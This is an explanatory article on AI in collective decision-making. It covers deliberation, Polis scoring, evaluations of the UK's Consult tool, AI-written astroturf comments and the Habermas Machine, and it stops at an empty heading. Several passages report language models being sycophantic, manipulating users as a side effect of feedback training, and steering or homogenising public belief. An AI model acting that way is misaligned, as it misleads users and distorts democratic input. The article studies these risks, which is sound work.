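# AI in collective decision-making and the risk of concentrated influence over public belief

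## Collective decisions, epistemic influence and where AI enters

AI in collective decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence to help groups settle questions such as what a law should say, how a city spends its budget, or which factual claims a debate can rest on. Researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed it for legislatures, public agencies, courts, science and open public debate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook on the subject, with 34 chapters on topics ranging from voting methods to YouTube's recommendations. The proposals raise concern because a system that can summarise a debate or explain a policy can also change what people believe, and a few companies supply most of these systems.

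### Deliberation, aggregation and the problem of size

Groups make decisions by aggregation and deliberation, and most institutions use both. Aggregation combines separate judgments or preferences into one result, as an election does. In deliberation, people who must decide something together exchange reasons and may change their views. A jury, for example, deliberates and then aggregates its members' judgments with a vote. Aggregation doesn't change the preferences it combines, so if voters know little about a pension reform, even an accurate count of their votes will reflect poorly informed opinions.

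In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, James Fishkin (2019) argues that modern reforms have mostly extended the aggregation of individual preferences. Primaries, referendums and opinion polls gave the public more power but little reason to study how to use it. He favours a remedy from ancient Athens. In the Athenian Assembly, some 6,000 of the 30,000 to 60,000 eligible men voted by show of hands, and skilled orators could talk them into disastrous wars. When the Athenians restored their democracy after the Peloponnesian War, they used panels drawn by lot to check the Assembly. A Council of 500 decided which proposals reached the Assembly. The Assembly's decrees became law only if a second panel, the nomothetai, heard arguments for and against them for a day and approved them by majority.

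One modern descendant is the citizens' assembly, in which citizens chosen by lot learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Fishkin designed another, the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of people discuss an issue, question experts and fill out surveys that show how their views have changed.

Citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls are small and slow. Česnulaitytė, using a 2020 database from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, reports that the average citizens' assembly had 90 people, who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, though that average covers only six assemblies, in Canada and Ireland. Lighter formats are more common, and Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, found an average of 3.7 full meeting days across all types of representative deliberation. Even so, about half of the cases with known preparation times needed at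 least 12 weeks before the first meeting. A Deliberative Poll usually gathers around 500 people, and Democracy Journal describes the difficulty as getting from 500 people to 300 million.

Such a group can be representative even though it is small. As Fishkin points out, the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the sample size. That is about 4 percentage points for 500 people and 10 points for 90. But the formula assumes a random sample, and people who agree to spend 19 days on electoral reform may differ from those who decline.

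Deliberation within a sample also does not change the views of people outside it. Fishkin calls its result a hypothetical inference about what the population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. People who have not done so and still hold the opposite view may see little reason to defer to the sample.

Fishkin's trilemma generalises the difficulty. It concerns three goals, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) sets out as political equality (every voice or vote counts equally), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (citizens consider the issue thoughtfully). Familiar institutions manage two at a time:

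- A general election has equality and inclusion. But a voter with one vote among millions has little incentive to study the issues.
- An open online forum can have inclusion and deliberation. Unequal access and organised interests then give some people far more voice than others.
- A Deliberative Poll has equality, because everyone has the same chance of selection, and it has deliberation. It leaves out nearly the whole population.

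The trilemma describes existing institutions and is not a logical necessity. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have designed a "Deliberation Day" that would engage an entire population, so all three goals are compatible, at least on paper. The obstacles are practical, since someone would have to moderate an enormous number of small groups and read what they produced.

### What AI is supposed to add

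Most current proposals give that work to a language model, an AI system that learns from text and can write, summarise, answer questions and converse. Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how the documents in a vast collection continue. This makes it fluent and gives it a lot of information, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then commonly refine it with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would approve of a given text. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Finally, developers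 adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

People's approval of an answer is an imperfect measure of its quality. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe language models as tending to be sycophantic, meaning that they express views the user may share even when those views are untrue. They trace this to the feedback step, where people tend to reward answers that echo their own sentiments.

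Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that such models can end the choice between "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". Traditional deliberation needs trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants, which is why citizens' assemblies typically stay between 50 and 200 people. Enríquez and colleagues identify three tasks in which an extra participant would cost only some computing:

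- **Reflection.** A model asks a participant who is new to a contentious topic to spell out the reasons for her own view.
- **Synthesis.** A model clusters and summarises thousands of contributions, which teams of facilitators would otherwise have to read and sort.
- **Moderation.** A model checks civility, recommends comments worth answering and helps to keep a few voices from dominating.

They add that the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

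Enríquez and colleagues argue that people should still make the decisions, and they would keep language models separate from formal decisions. Their four principles are that any AI system used in collective decision-making should preserve citizens' agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equal participation, and augment active citizenship without replacing it. They also distinguish tools that find agreement among positions people have already voiced from tools that generate the consensus text, which they think risk replacing deliberation. That concern is relevant to the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that drafts statements for a divided group to endorse.

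The saving that Enríquez and colleagues describe goes to the organiser, while participants still have to read, listen and think. They say that nobody can shorten this work without losing the change of mind that makes deliberation valuable. Cheaper moderation lets an organiser accommodate a million participants, but it doesn't give people a new reason to take part. Those who volunteer will also not be a random sample, so the equality part of the trilemma remains a problem.

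Keeping synthesis to a helping role is also harder than the principles suggest. Anyone who reduces ten thousand comments to a page chooses what to leave out. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that model-written summaries underrepresented minority perspectives and changed with the order of the input. If participants or officials work from such a summary, the model has already affected the decision.

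Some sceptics reject the whole approach, arguing that algorithms encode their creators' values and bring in a new form of technocratic control. Enríquez and colleagues reply that the real alternative is to leave civic debate on platforms built to maximise engagement. That is fair about social media, but they leave out a middle option that they acknowledge elsewhere: well-designed discussion platforms without AI, which already support productive exchange at modest scale. They are cautious about the evidence, claiming that the components can work in carefully designed settings but not that they already do so reliably across deployments.

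### One public decision in three stages

Deliberation is only one part of making a public decision. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats institutions as information-processing systems with three linked stages: input, processing and feedback.

In the input stage, citizens and groups send demands, preferences and information to the institution through votes, petitions, protests, lawsuits or written comments. AI can enter before a resident writes anything, when she asks a chatbot how the restriction would affect rents and forms her opinion from the answer. It enters again if she asks the chatbot to draft her comment.

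In the processing stage, the institution aggregates, prioritises and adjudicates what it has received. City staff might use a model to group the comments by theme, fact-check them, summarise them for councillors and set out the options.

In the feedback stage, the city announces its decision and the reasons in a form that people can understand and contest. A model might write the plain-language version or translate it. Many residents may skip the official text and ask their own chatbot what happened, and that answer shapes what they demand next time. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and AI takes all of these roles across the three stages.

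Governance depends on the links between stages as well as the stages themselves, and a link can fail even when no single AI output is at fault. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a comment process with strong identity checks, so that every submission comes from a real person. Officials have long treated the coherence, polish and volume of comments as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once everyone has an AI ghostwriter, those signs become much less reliable, and officials can misread the public even though every comment is genuine.

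Polished writing was never a neutral signal, however. In a chapter of the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce, Sharoff argues that deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument, and that AI can help others turn lived experience into arguments that institutions recognise. AI ghostwriting may therefore make the pool of commenters fairer, even though it makes comments harder to interpret. Which effect is larger will depend on who uses the tools.

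Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven ways in which AI can damage the loop. For each, they consider the role of alignment, which is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

| Failure | Where it strikes | What goes wrong | Role of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Public beliefs | Reliance on similarly tuned models narrows the ideas people express | Current methods contribute |
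| Belief reinforcement | Public beliefs | Personalised, sycophantic exchanges harden existing views | Current methods contribute |
| Congested bureaucracy | Processing | AI-written submissions exceed what agencies can read | Problem persists regardless |
| Epistemic flood | Processing | Plausible content costs far less to produce than to verify | Problem persists regardless |
| Unauditable authority | Accountability | Opacity, decision volume and barriers to access overwhelm oversight | Better methods could help |
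| Normative centralization | Authority | Governments that buy models take on the developers' values | Current methods contribute |
| Power concentration | All stages | AI replaces human labour and participation, and citizens lose leverage | Problem persists regardless |

They hold that all seven are already visible to varying degrees, which leaves open how large each one is.

### Epistemic security and concentrated influence

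Belief homogenization and belief reinforcement cause harm before any institution acts, by changing what people think and how they come to think it. Research on these harms is often called epistemic security research ("epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge and belief"). *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), the report that set out the idea, defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. The term also covers a society's ability to act on that information.

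A democracy that faces a pandemic or climate change has to coordinate millions of people, who must first believe roughly the same facts. *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* therefore worked through hypothetical crises in a series of workshops. The threats it lists include an attention economy that favours eye-catching content over truth, insular communities that reject challenges to their views, and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust, all three of which predate chatbots.

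Epistemic influence is the power to affect what people believe and how they come to believe it. Teachers, doctors and newspapers have it, and every society depends on it. It becomes concentrated when a few systems, or those who control them, hold it over a large population.

AI's influence on public belief depends partly on its reach. Summerfield and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading language models together probably had more than 100 million monthly users, and that at that scale even weak political biases could significantly shift the distribution of beliefs. If a bias moved one user in a hundred, it would move a million people in the same direction. This calculation does not show whether such a bias exists. They also report that the multiple-choice tests in which models lean libertarian and progressive represent ordinary use poorly, and that models tend to give balanced replies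 when they answer freely.

A search engine returns a ranked list of sources that the user can compare, while a chatbot typically returns one synthesis. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) calls this change "epistemic centralization". Private companies already had control over what people found through search rankings, but chatbot users no longer see by default when sources disagree.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases such as endorsing a claim primarily because an AI system endorsed it. Offloading can be harmless, as when someone accepts a recommendation about where to shop. A person may offload only partly, engaging with reasons and comparisons that the system provides, or may leave the system to form the belief. When many people or institutions rely on the same source, its faults lead them to make mistakes together, which is called correlated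 error.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion by reasons offers people considerations they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them or bypasses their reasoning. If a chatbot tells the resident who worries about holiday lets what a real study found about rents, it is persuading her with reasons. If it invents the study, or plays on her fear of losing her home while omitting an exemption that covers her, it is manipulating her.

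Researchers do not always distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the two together as significant shifts in opinion that a model causes through dialogue, "especially" when the influence is non-transparent or unfair and often against the target's interests. It then counts any significant shift as a success. This measure can show that opinions changed, but someone has to examine what the model wrote to learn whether argument or deception changed them.

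A common test for manipulation is whether the influence would persist if the person knew how it worked. This test catches invented studies and hidden sponsors, but it is not sufficient because, as Enríquez and colleagues note, a manipulative system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. People can respond to flattery, for example, even when they recognize it.

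Manipulation can also occur without anyone intending it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users and so unintentionally make their outputs more manipulative. Steering is a broader term for moving a group's decision in a particular direction, intentionally or not, and it can happen through honest persuasion. If most of an electorate heard sound arguments from one model that regularly left out the same considerations, the vote could come out differently even if the model never lied.

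### Three mechanisms of harm

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic risks as the dangers AI poses to people's shared ability to believe what is true, reason soundly and maintain good sources of information. It classifies these risks by mechanism.

Their first mechanism is persuasion and manipulation, which they divide by intent. Deliberate misuse includes economic or political manipulation, incitement to crime or radicalization, and escalation of conflicts. Sycophancy and risks to mental health are unintended harms.

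The second is cognitive offloading. People have long handed mental work to tools, but Yang and colleagues argue that AI enables this in a qualitatively different way and so risks cognitive decline. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical end point in which people depend completely on AI experts in fields that humans can mostly no longer understand.

The third mechanism is feedback loops between people and AI systems or among AI systems alone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives the example of an AI agent that reports news, which other AI systems then take in and spread. Yang and colleagues judge that such loops already make ideas more alike. They treat the opposite danger, a public that fragments into groups with little common ground, as a future possibility.

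Yang and colleagues expect the three mechanisms to amplify one another. Someone who has stopped checking claims is easier to mislead, and what they then write online can become training text for later models. Yang and colleagues also think AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve how societies reason, though they do not expect this to happen by default. Concentration affects how far the three mechanisms reach. A sycophantic model with a thousand users can directly mislead a thousand people, but if most of an electorate uses it, it changes the opinions that legislatures and agencies receive.

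## Collecting and summarising public opinion

Public consultations collect votes, free text or both. Officials can count votes quickly but learn little from them about people's reasons, which free text explains more fully but can take weeks to read. Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, analyses votes for points of agreement, and language models can sort and summarise free text. Both tools affect which opinions officials notice first.

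### How Polis finds agreement

Participants in a Polis conversation respond to a question, such as how a city should regulate holiday lets. They write short statements, ideally with one idea each, and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The statements appear one at a time in a semi-random order, and few participants vote on all of them.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis analyses it in four steps:

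1. It fills the empty cells with estimates, because most people have skipped many statements.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions. With 200 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which participants differ most, and Polis uses the top two to draw a flat map on which people with similar votes sit close together.
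3. It divides the map into opinion groups. An algorithm called k-means places a few centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. It scores each statement by its support across the groups.

The non-profit behind Polis gives the formula in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a randomly chosen member agrees with the statement:

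(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. With the added 1 and 2, the estimate is 50% when nobody in a group has voted, and a single early vote can't move it to 0% or 100%.

Suppose a conversation has a group of 100 people and a group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Overall support | Score |
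|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 70% | 96/102 × 11/52 ≈ 0.20 |
| B | 60 | 35 | 63% | 61/102 × 36/52 ≈ 0.41 |

Statement A has more supporters, but statement B scores twice as high because most people in both groups accept it. This scoring method is a form of bridging, which X's Community Notes system also uses to decide which reader-written corrections appear on the site.

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. If Polis treated the same 150 people as one group, A would win, scoring 0.70 to B's 0.63. A united minority can lower the score of a statement it opposes, but only if it is distinct enough on the map to form its own cluster. A few dozen disabled residents scattered through a conversation of thousands may not have that protection.

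Remesh, a commercial platform, uses groups that the organiser specifies in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its lowest approval in any group. Multiplying the groups' approval rates can produce a different ranking. For example, a statement with 95% approval in one group and 55% in the other scores higher than one with 65% in both if the rates are multiplied (0.52 against 0.42), but lower if the minimum is used (0.55 against 0.65). Each rule involves a judgement about how much enthusiasm in one group can make up for reluctance in the other, so neither is neutral.

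Taiwan used Polis to inform its national policy on ridesharing, but it's unclear how well Polis results represent a population, because people choose whether to take part. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* notes that observers have asked whether Polis is a survey or a way to build consensus. The distinction matters because participants may see results while they are still voting, which would be a flaw in a survey but might help a group seeking agreement. *Computing Consensus*, an academic study of the project, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy also produce a particular idea of what democracy is. Polis's formula reflects part of that idea by prioritising broad acceptance over majority support and ignoring how strongly people feel.

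### What language models add

Polis needs opinions as short statements that people can vote on. Language models can work with longer and messier contributions, and organisers use these models, or propose using them, to interview participants and to sort and summarise their responses.

Interviewing is the least developed of the three. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes "conversational storytelling agents", chatbots that could bring personal stories into a deliberation. But a model that rewrites these stories as formal arguments could remove the details that made them informative.

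A model sorts free-text responses by proposing a list of themes and labelling each response with those that apply. It summarises them by writing a short account of the whole set. Projects of this kind include Engaged California, "broad listening" in Japan and Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026).

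The UK government has published detailed evaluations of Consult, its tool for sorting responses to public consultations. Consult first generates a list of themes from all the responses to a question. Policy staff then merge, edit, add or remove themes, and a language model assigns each response to one or more of them. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original responses.

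### Consult compared with human analysts

Consult's evaluators compare its labels with those of human reviewers using the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each response and take the average.

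*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. A UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives scores for a review of the water industry. In the largest of the three tests, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits.

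| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Human reviewers often disagree with each other about themes, so it isn't sensible to expect Consult to agree with them perfectly. On the benefits consultation, two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, while one reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73%. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

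The design of the test weakens that conclusion. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, showed its reviewers Consult's answer before they gave their own. Suppose two reviewers each independently correct a random fifth of Consult's labels. Each then agrees with Consult on 80% of responses, but both leave the label unchanged on only 64%, so they agree with each other less than either agrees with Consult. Even mediocre labels would produce this pattern if two people edited them lightly. A fairer test would have reviewers label the responses without seeing Consult's suggestions.

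The two benefits scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between them. Scores can differ widely between phases. On a separate batch of responses from a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other, and about 0.86 against one reviewer in the second. How well the model interpreted the text is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

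Policymakers tend to care more about the order of themes than about exact counts. In the benefits test, themes moved by half a place on average when the evaluators replaced Consult's labels with the reviewers'. The calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, which are the most likely to include unusual concerns. In the Scottish test, Makinson and colleagues found that differences had a negligible effect on the rankings overall. But the top theme differed on the question they chose as an illustration. Consult put theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277, while the reviewers put B first with 329 and A second with 250.

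The savings are easier to establish. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government expects the tool to save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, which it values at £20 million in staff costs. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, reports that initial tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. But the £240 covers only the sorting, and a full comparison would include the cost of development, maintenance and the staff who approve the themes.

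The savings also depend on people checking less. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that speed, they could check about 4,000 responses in 22 hours, or 8% of those in the water review. The UK government has said that Consult will soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they will still review the themes and can search the results.

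Consult has moved beyond isolated trials, and the UK government counts 38 live consultations in 10 departments. It plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The UK government's *Consult* (2026), a registration page from July, says demand exceeds capacity. The housing ministry is also exploring AI for consultations on local plans. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) says the responses take weeks to read and categorise.

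Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) assessed public confidence in Consult, but not the tool's accuracy. The innovation charity brought together 144 people, broadly reflective of the UK public, in 18 small groups. After discussing the tool, 67% agreed that it would benefit consultations and 10% disagreed. Fewer, 45%, thought its benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% disagreed. Most participants (85%) considered human oversight a necessary safeguard, and they wanted the share of responses that people check to depend on the topic. The planned move away from individual review therefore affects a safeguard on which much of this support depended.

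### Summaries that lose minority views

Consult's first live test shows how a theme can disappear. Reviewers could mark a response "Other" if it made a relevant point that the list of themes did not cover. They used this label 793 times, for 14% of responses, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were errors or recorded general disapproval. But the reviewers later reflected that Consult's original long list had contained most of the missing themes. Consult dropped these themes when it condensed the long list into a short one, and its labelling step rarely flagged the gaps.

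Free-form summaries carry a similar risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures it for 18 language models. The researchers asked 4,500 Americans to write an opinion on a public question and then rate an AI summary of other people's opinions on the same question. They used most of these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a particular opinion.

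The researchers then collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. Each participant said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. In the models' summaries, those who said it did consistently received lower representation scores than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

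People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find the opinions that were most unusual in content. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%, but the average gaps were similar, at 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the difference was at most 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain the result.

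The gaps are real, but their size is uncertain. The scoring model's predictions correlate only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48. Participants who considered themselves a minority often wrote hesitant answers, such as saying that more data was needed, which may be hard for any summary to represent. A short summary of 1,000 opinions must also leave things out, and the researchers compared models only with one another, so human analysts might do no better. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but the tests it reports found no meaningful effect from rearranging the opinions.

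How much the loss matters depends on what the institution does with the input. US agencies that propose a regulation must invite public comment, and courts expect them to respond to significant points no matter how few people raise them. Spangher and colleagues assembled 42.3 million such comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them to changes in the rules. Agencies had directly adopted the wording of about 11% of the comments linked to a revised provision and 26% of those linked to an entirely new one. A single technical comment can therefore change a rule, but a summary that ranks themes by frequency could make that comment easy to miss.

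An agency could not get the same value by asking a model what the public would say. When Spangher and colleagues had models give feedback on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of that feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models' criticisms were general, with few citations and little lived experience. Most models agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. Telling them to adopt a particular group's perspective did not remove this skew.

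Developers and officials have tried several remedies for lost views:

- The current version of Consult has policy staff choose themes from the long list. On the benefits consultation, reviewers then marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above". That looks better than the 14% in Scotland, but the topic and the labels differed, and it still amounts to some 3,200 responses.
- Evaluators can check whether the tool serves particular groups worse. On the benefits consultation, 4.41% of responses from disabled people fell outside the themes, against 4.39% from people without a disability. Consult's F1 scores for the two groups were also nearly identical. The comparison says nothing about people with unusual opinions within either group.
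- For the water review, staff also read responses from stakeholders in detail. This guards against losing expert evidence, but it gives recognised organisations more attention than individuals.
- Polis shows the statements that are most typical of each opinion group as well as those that all groups accept. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* presents this as a way for participants to see where people who think differently stand.

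### When submissions become cheap to write

All of these tools depend on submissions reflecting what people think. Organised campaigns made submissions a less reliable guide to opinion long before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them copies of a template. Copies are easy to recognise, but a language model can write a differently worded letter for every supporter of a campaign, which makes an organised effort look like thousands of people writing independently.

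A dispute over air pollution in California shows how AI could distort public comment and how hard this is to prove. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered rules that would have added fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an item. On these rules it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing custom letters. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

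The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed sending the message and three said they knew nothing about it. That is far too few to estimate how many of the emails were unauthorised. CiviClick denies sending any without consent or using AI to fabricate them. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, has a headline stronger than its reporting supports, since the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the campaign's organiser also claimed that almost 40 local governments were opposed, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

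In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). "Astroturf" is fake grassroots support. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had backed the rules, so its allegations come from one side of the dispute. It also alleges that an industry coalition used another AI platform, Speak4, to lobby the Bay Area's air regulator, and it quotes an activist who says residents found emails in their names that they had never written.

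Better evidence about fluency comes from Change.org, a petition website that in 2023 added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that all four countries shared. The paper estimates that more than half of the petitions from people with access were AI-generated.

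Access to the tool made the median petition 49% longer, from 110 words to about 164, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters judged the writing better and more persuasive, but the share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

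Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with more varied vocabulary tended to attract more support, probably because more committed or capable writers wrote them. With the tool, many more petitions had these features but did not gain the support that used to accompany them, so length and vocabulary became weaker signs of a promising cause. The number of petitions did not rise, however. Corpus and colleagues therefore provide evidence that AI makes fluent writing a less reliable signal, but not that easier writing leads ordinary users to flood a platform. The flood in California came from a paid campaign that contacted more than half a million people.

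Officials and researchers have several ways to limit the damage, each with a gap.

Software can group near-identical submissions so that a template counts as one argument. Spangher and colleagues do this with an algorithm called MinHash, which breaks each text into small pieces and compares compact fingerprints of them. This works for copies of a form letter, which share most of their pieces, but it may miss AI rewrites of the letter, which can share very few. Grouping texts by meaning would catch more rewrites, but it would also group submissions from people who had reached the same view independently.

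When campaign submissions arrive through a known channel, analysts can also handle them separately, as the evaluators of Consult did with the batch from the campaign website. Asking senders to confirm their messages can expose impersonation, but the California agency tried it after the fact and hardly anyone answered. Asking for confirmation at the time of submission would produce more replies but require extra effort from honest participants. A 2019 California law requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people about politics. The law does not mention AI, and a real resident who approves an AI-written letter is not a bot.

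Agencies can also give less weight to the number of submissions. If a consultation is looking for new facts and arguments, further versions of the same letter add nothing, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If officials also want to know how many people hold a view, they can survey a random sample. Because officials select the respondents, a campaign cannot add more of its own.

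## Drafting statements that a divided group can endorse

Polis can find agreement only on statements that participants write. If each side describes its position in terms the other rejects, no statement will score well, even when both sides could accept some wording that nobody has proposed. A language model can propose such wording, with the aim of producing a common-ground statement, which people who disagree can all endorse.

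The best-known system for writing such statements is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their summary, he proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

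### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine copies a human technique called caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. The members of a group never talk to each other. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
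2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements.
5. The members rate and rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
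6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The model writes revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank these too.
8. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

The members therefore vote in the elections in steps 5 and 7, but the election in step 4 uses predicted votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers these preferences instead of asking for them. This saves the members from reading dozens of drafts, but they never see most of the options.

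DeepMind built both models from Chinchilla, an older language model. The model that writes the statements has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepMind trained it further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on earlier participants' rankings. It uses the same preference formula as the reward models used to train chatbots, but it also takes one person's opinion as input, so it can predict how each member would score a draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper by much of the same team, reports that in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to endorsement.

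### One simulated election

Suppose the model has drafted three statements about the voting age. A would lower it to 16 now, C would keep it at 18, and B would try out votes at 16 in local elections first. The reward model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

- Two members rank A over B over C.
- Two members rank C over B over A.
- One member ranks B over A over C.

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. A runoff would then give A a 3–2 victory and leave two people with their least favourite statement. The Schulze method instead compares every pair of statements:

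| Contest | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3–2 | B |
| B against C | 3–2 | B |
| A against C | 3–2 | A |

B wins both of its contests, and therefore the election, with only one first choice. Nobody ranked it last.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, X beats Y by 7–2, Y beats Z by 6–3, and Z beats X by 5–4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, scoring each chain by the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from X to Z through Y scores 6, while Z's direct victory over X scores only 5, so X ranks above Z. X also ranks above Y and wins.

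The Schulze method also keeps nearly identical drafts from splitting their supporters' votes, as they would under many voting rules. This is useful because a language model may write several such drafts.

However, rankings don't show how strongly people feel. The four members who ranked B second might find it almost ideal or barely tolerable, and B would win either way. The method also favours compromise only when no draft has a majority of first choices. If three of the five members put the same statement first, it beats every rival, even if the other two strongly dislike it.

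### What the 2024 study found

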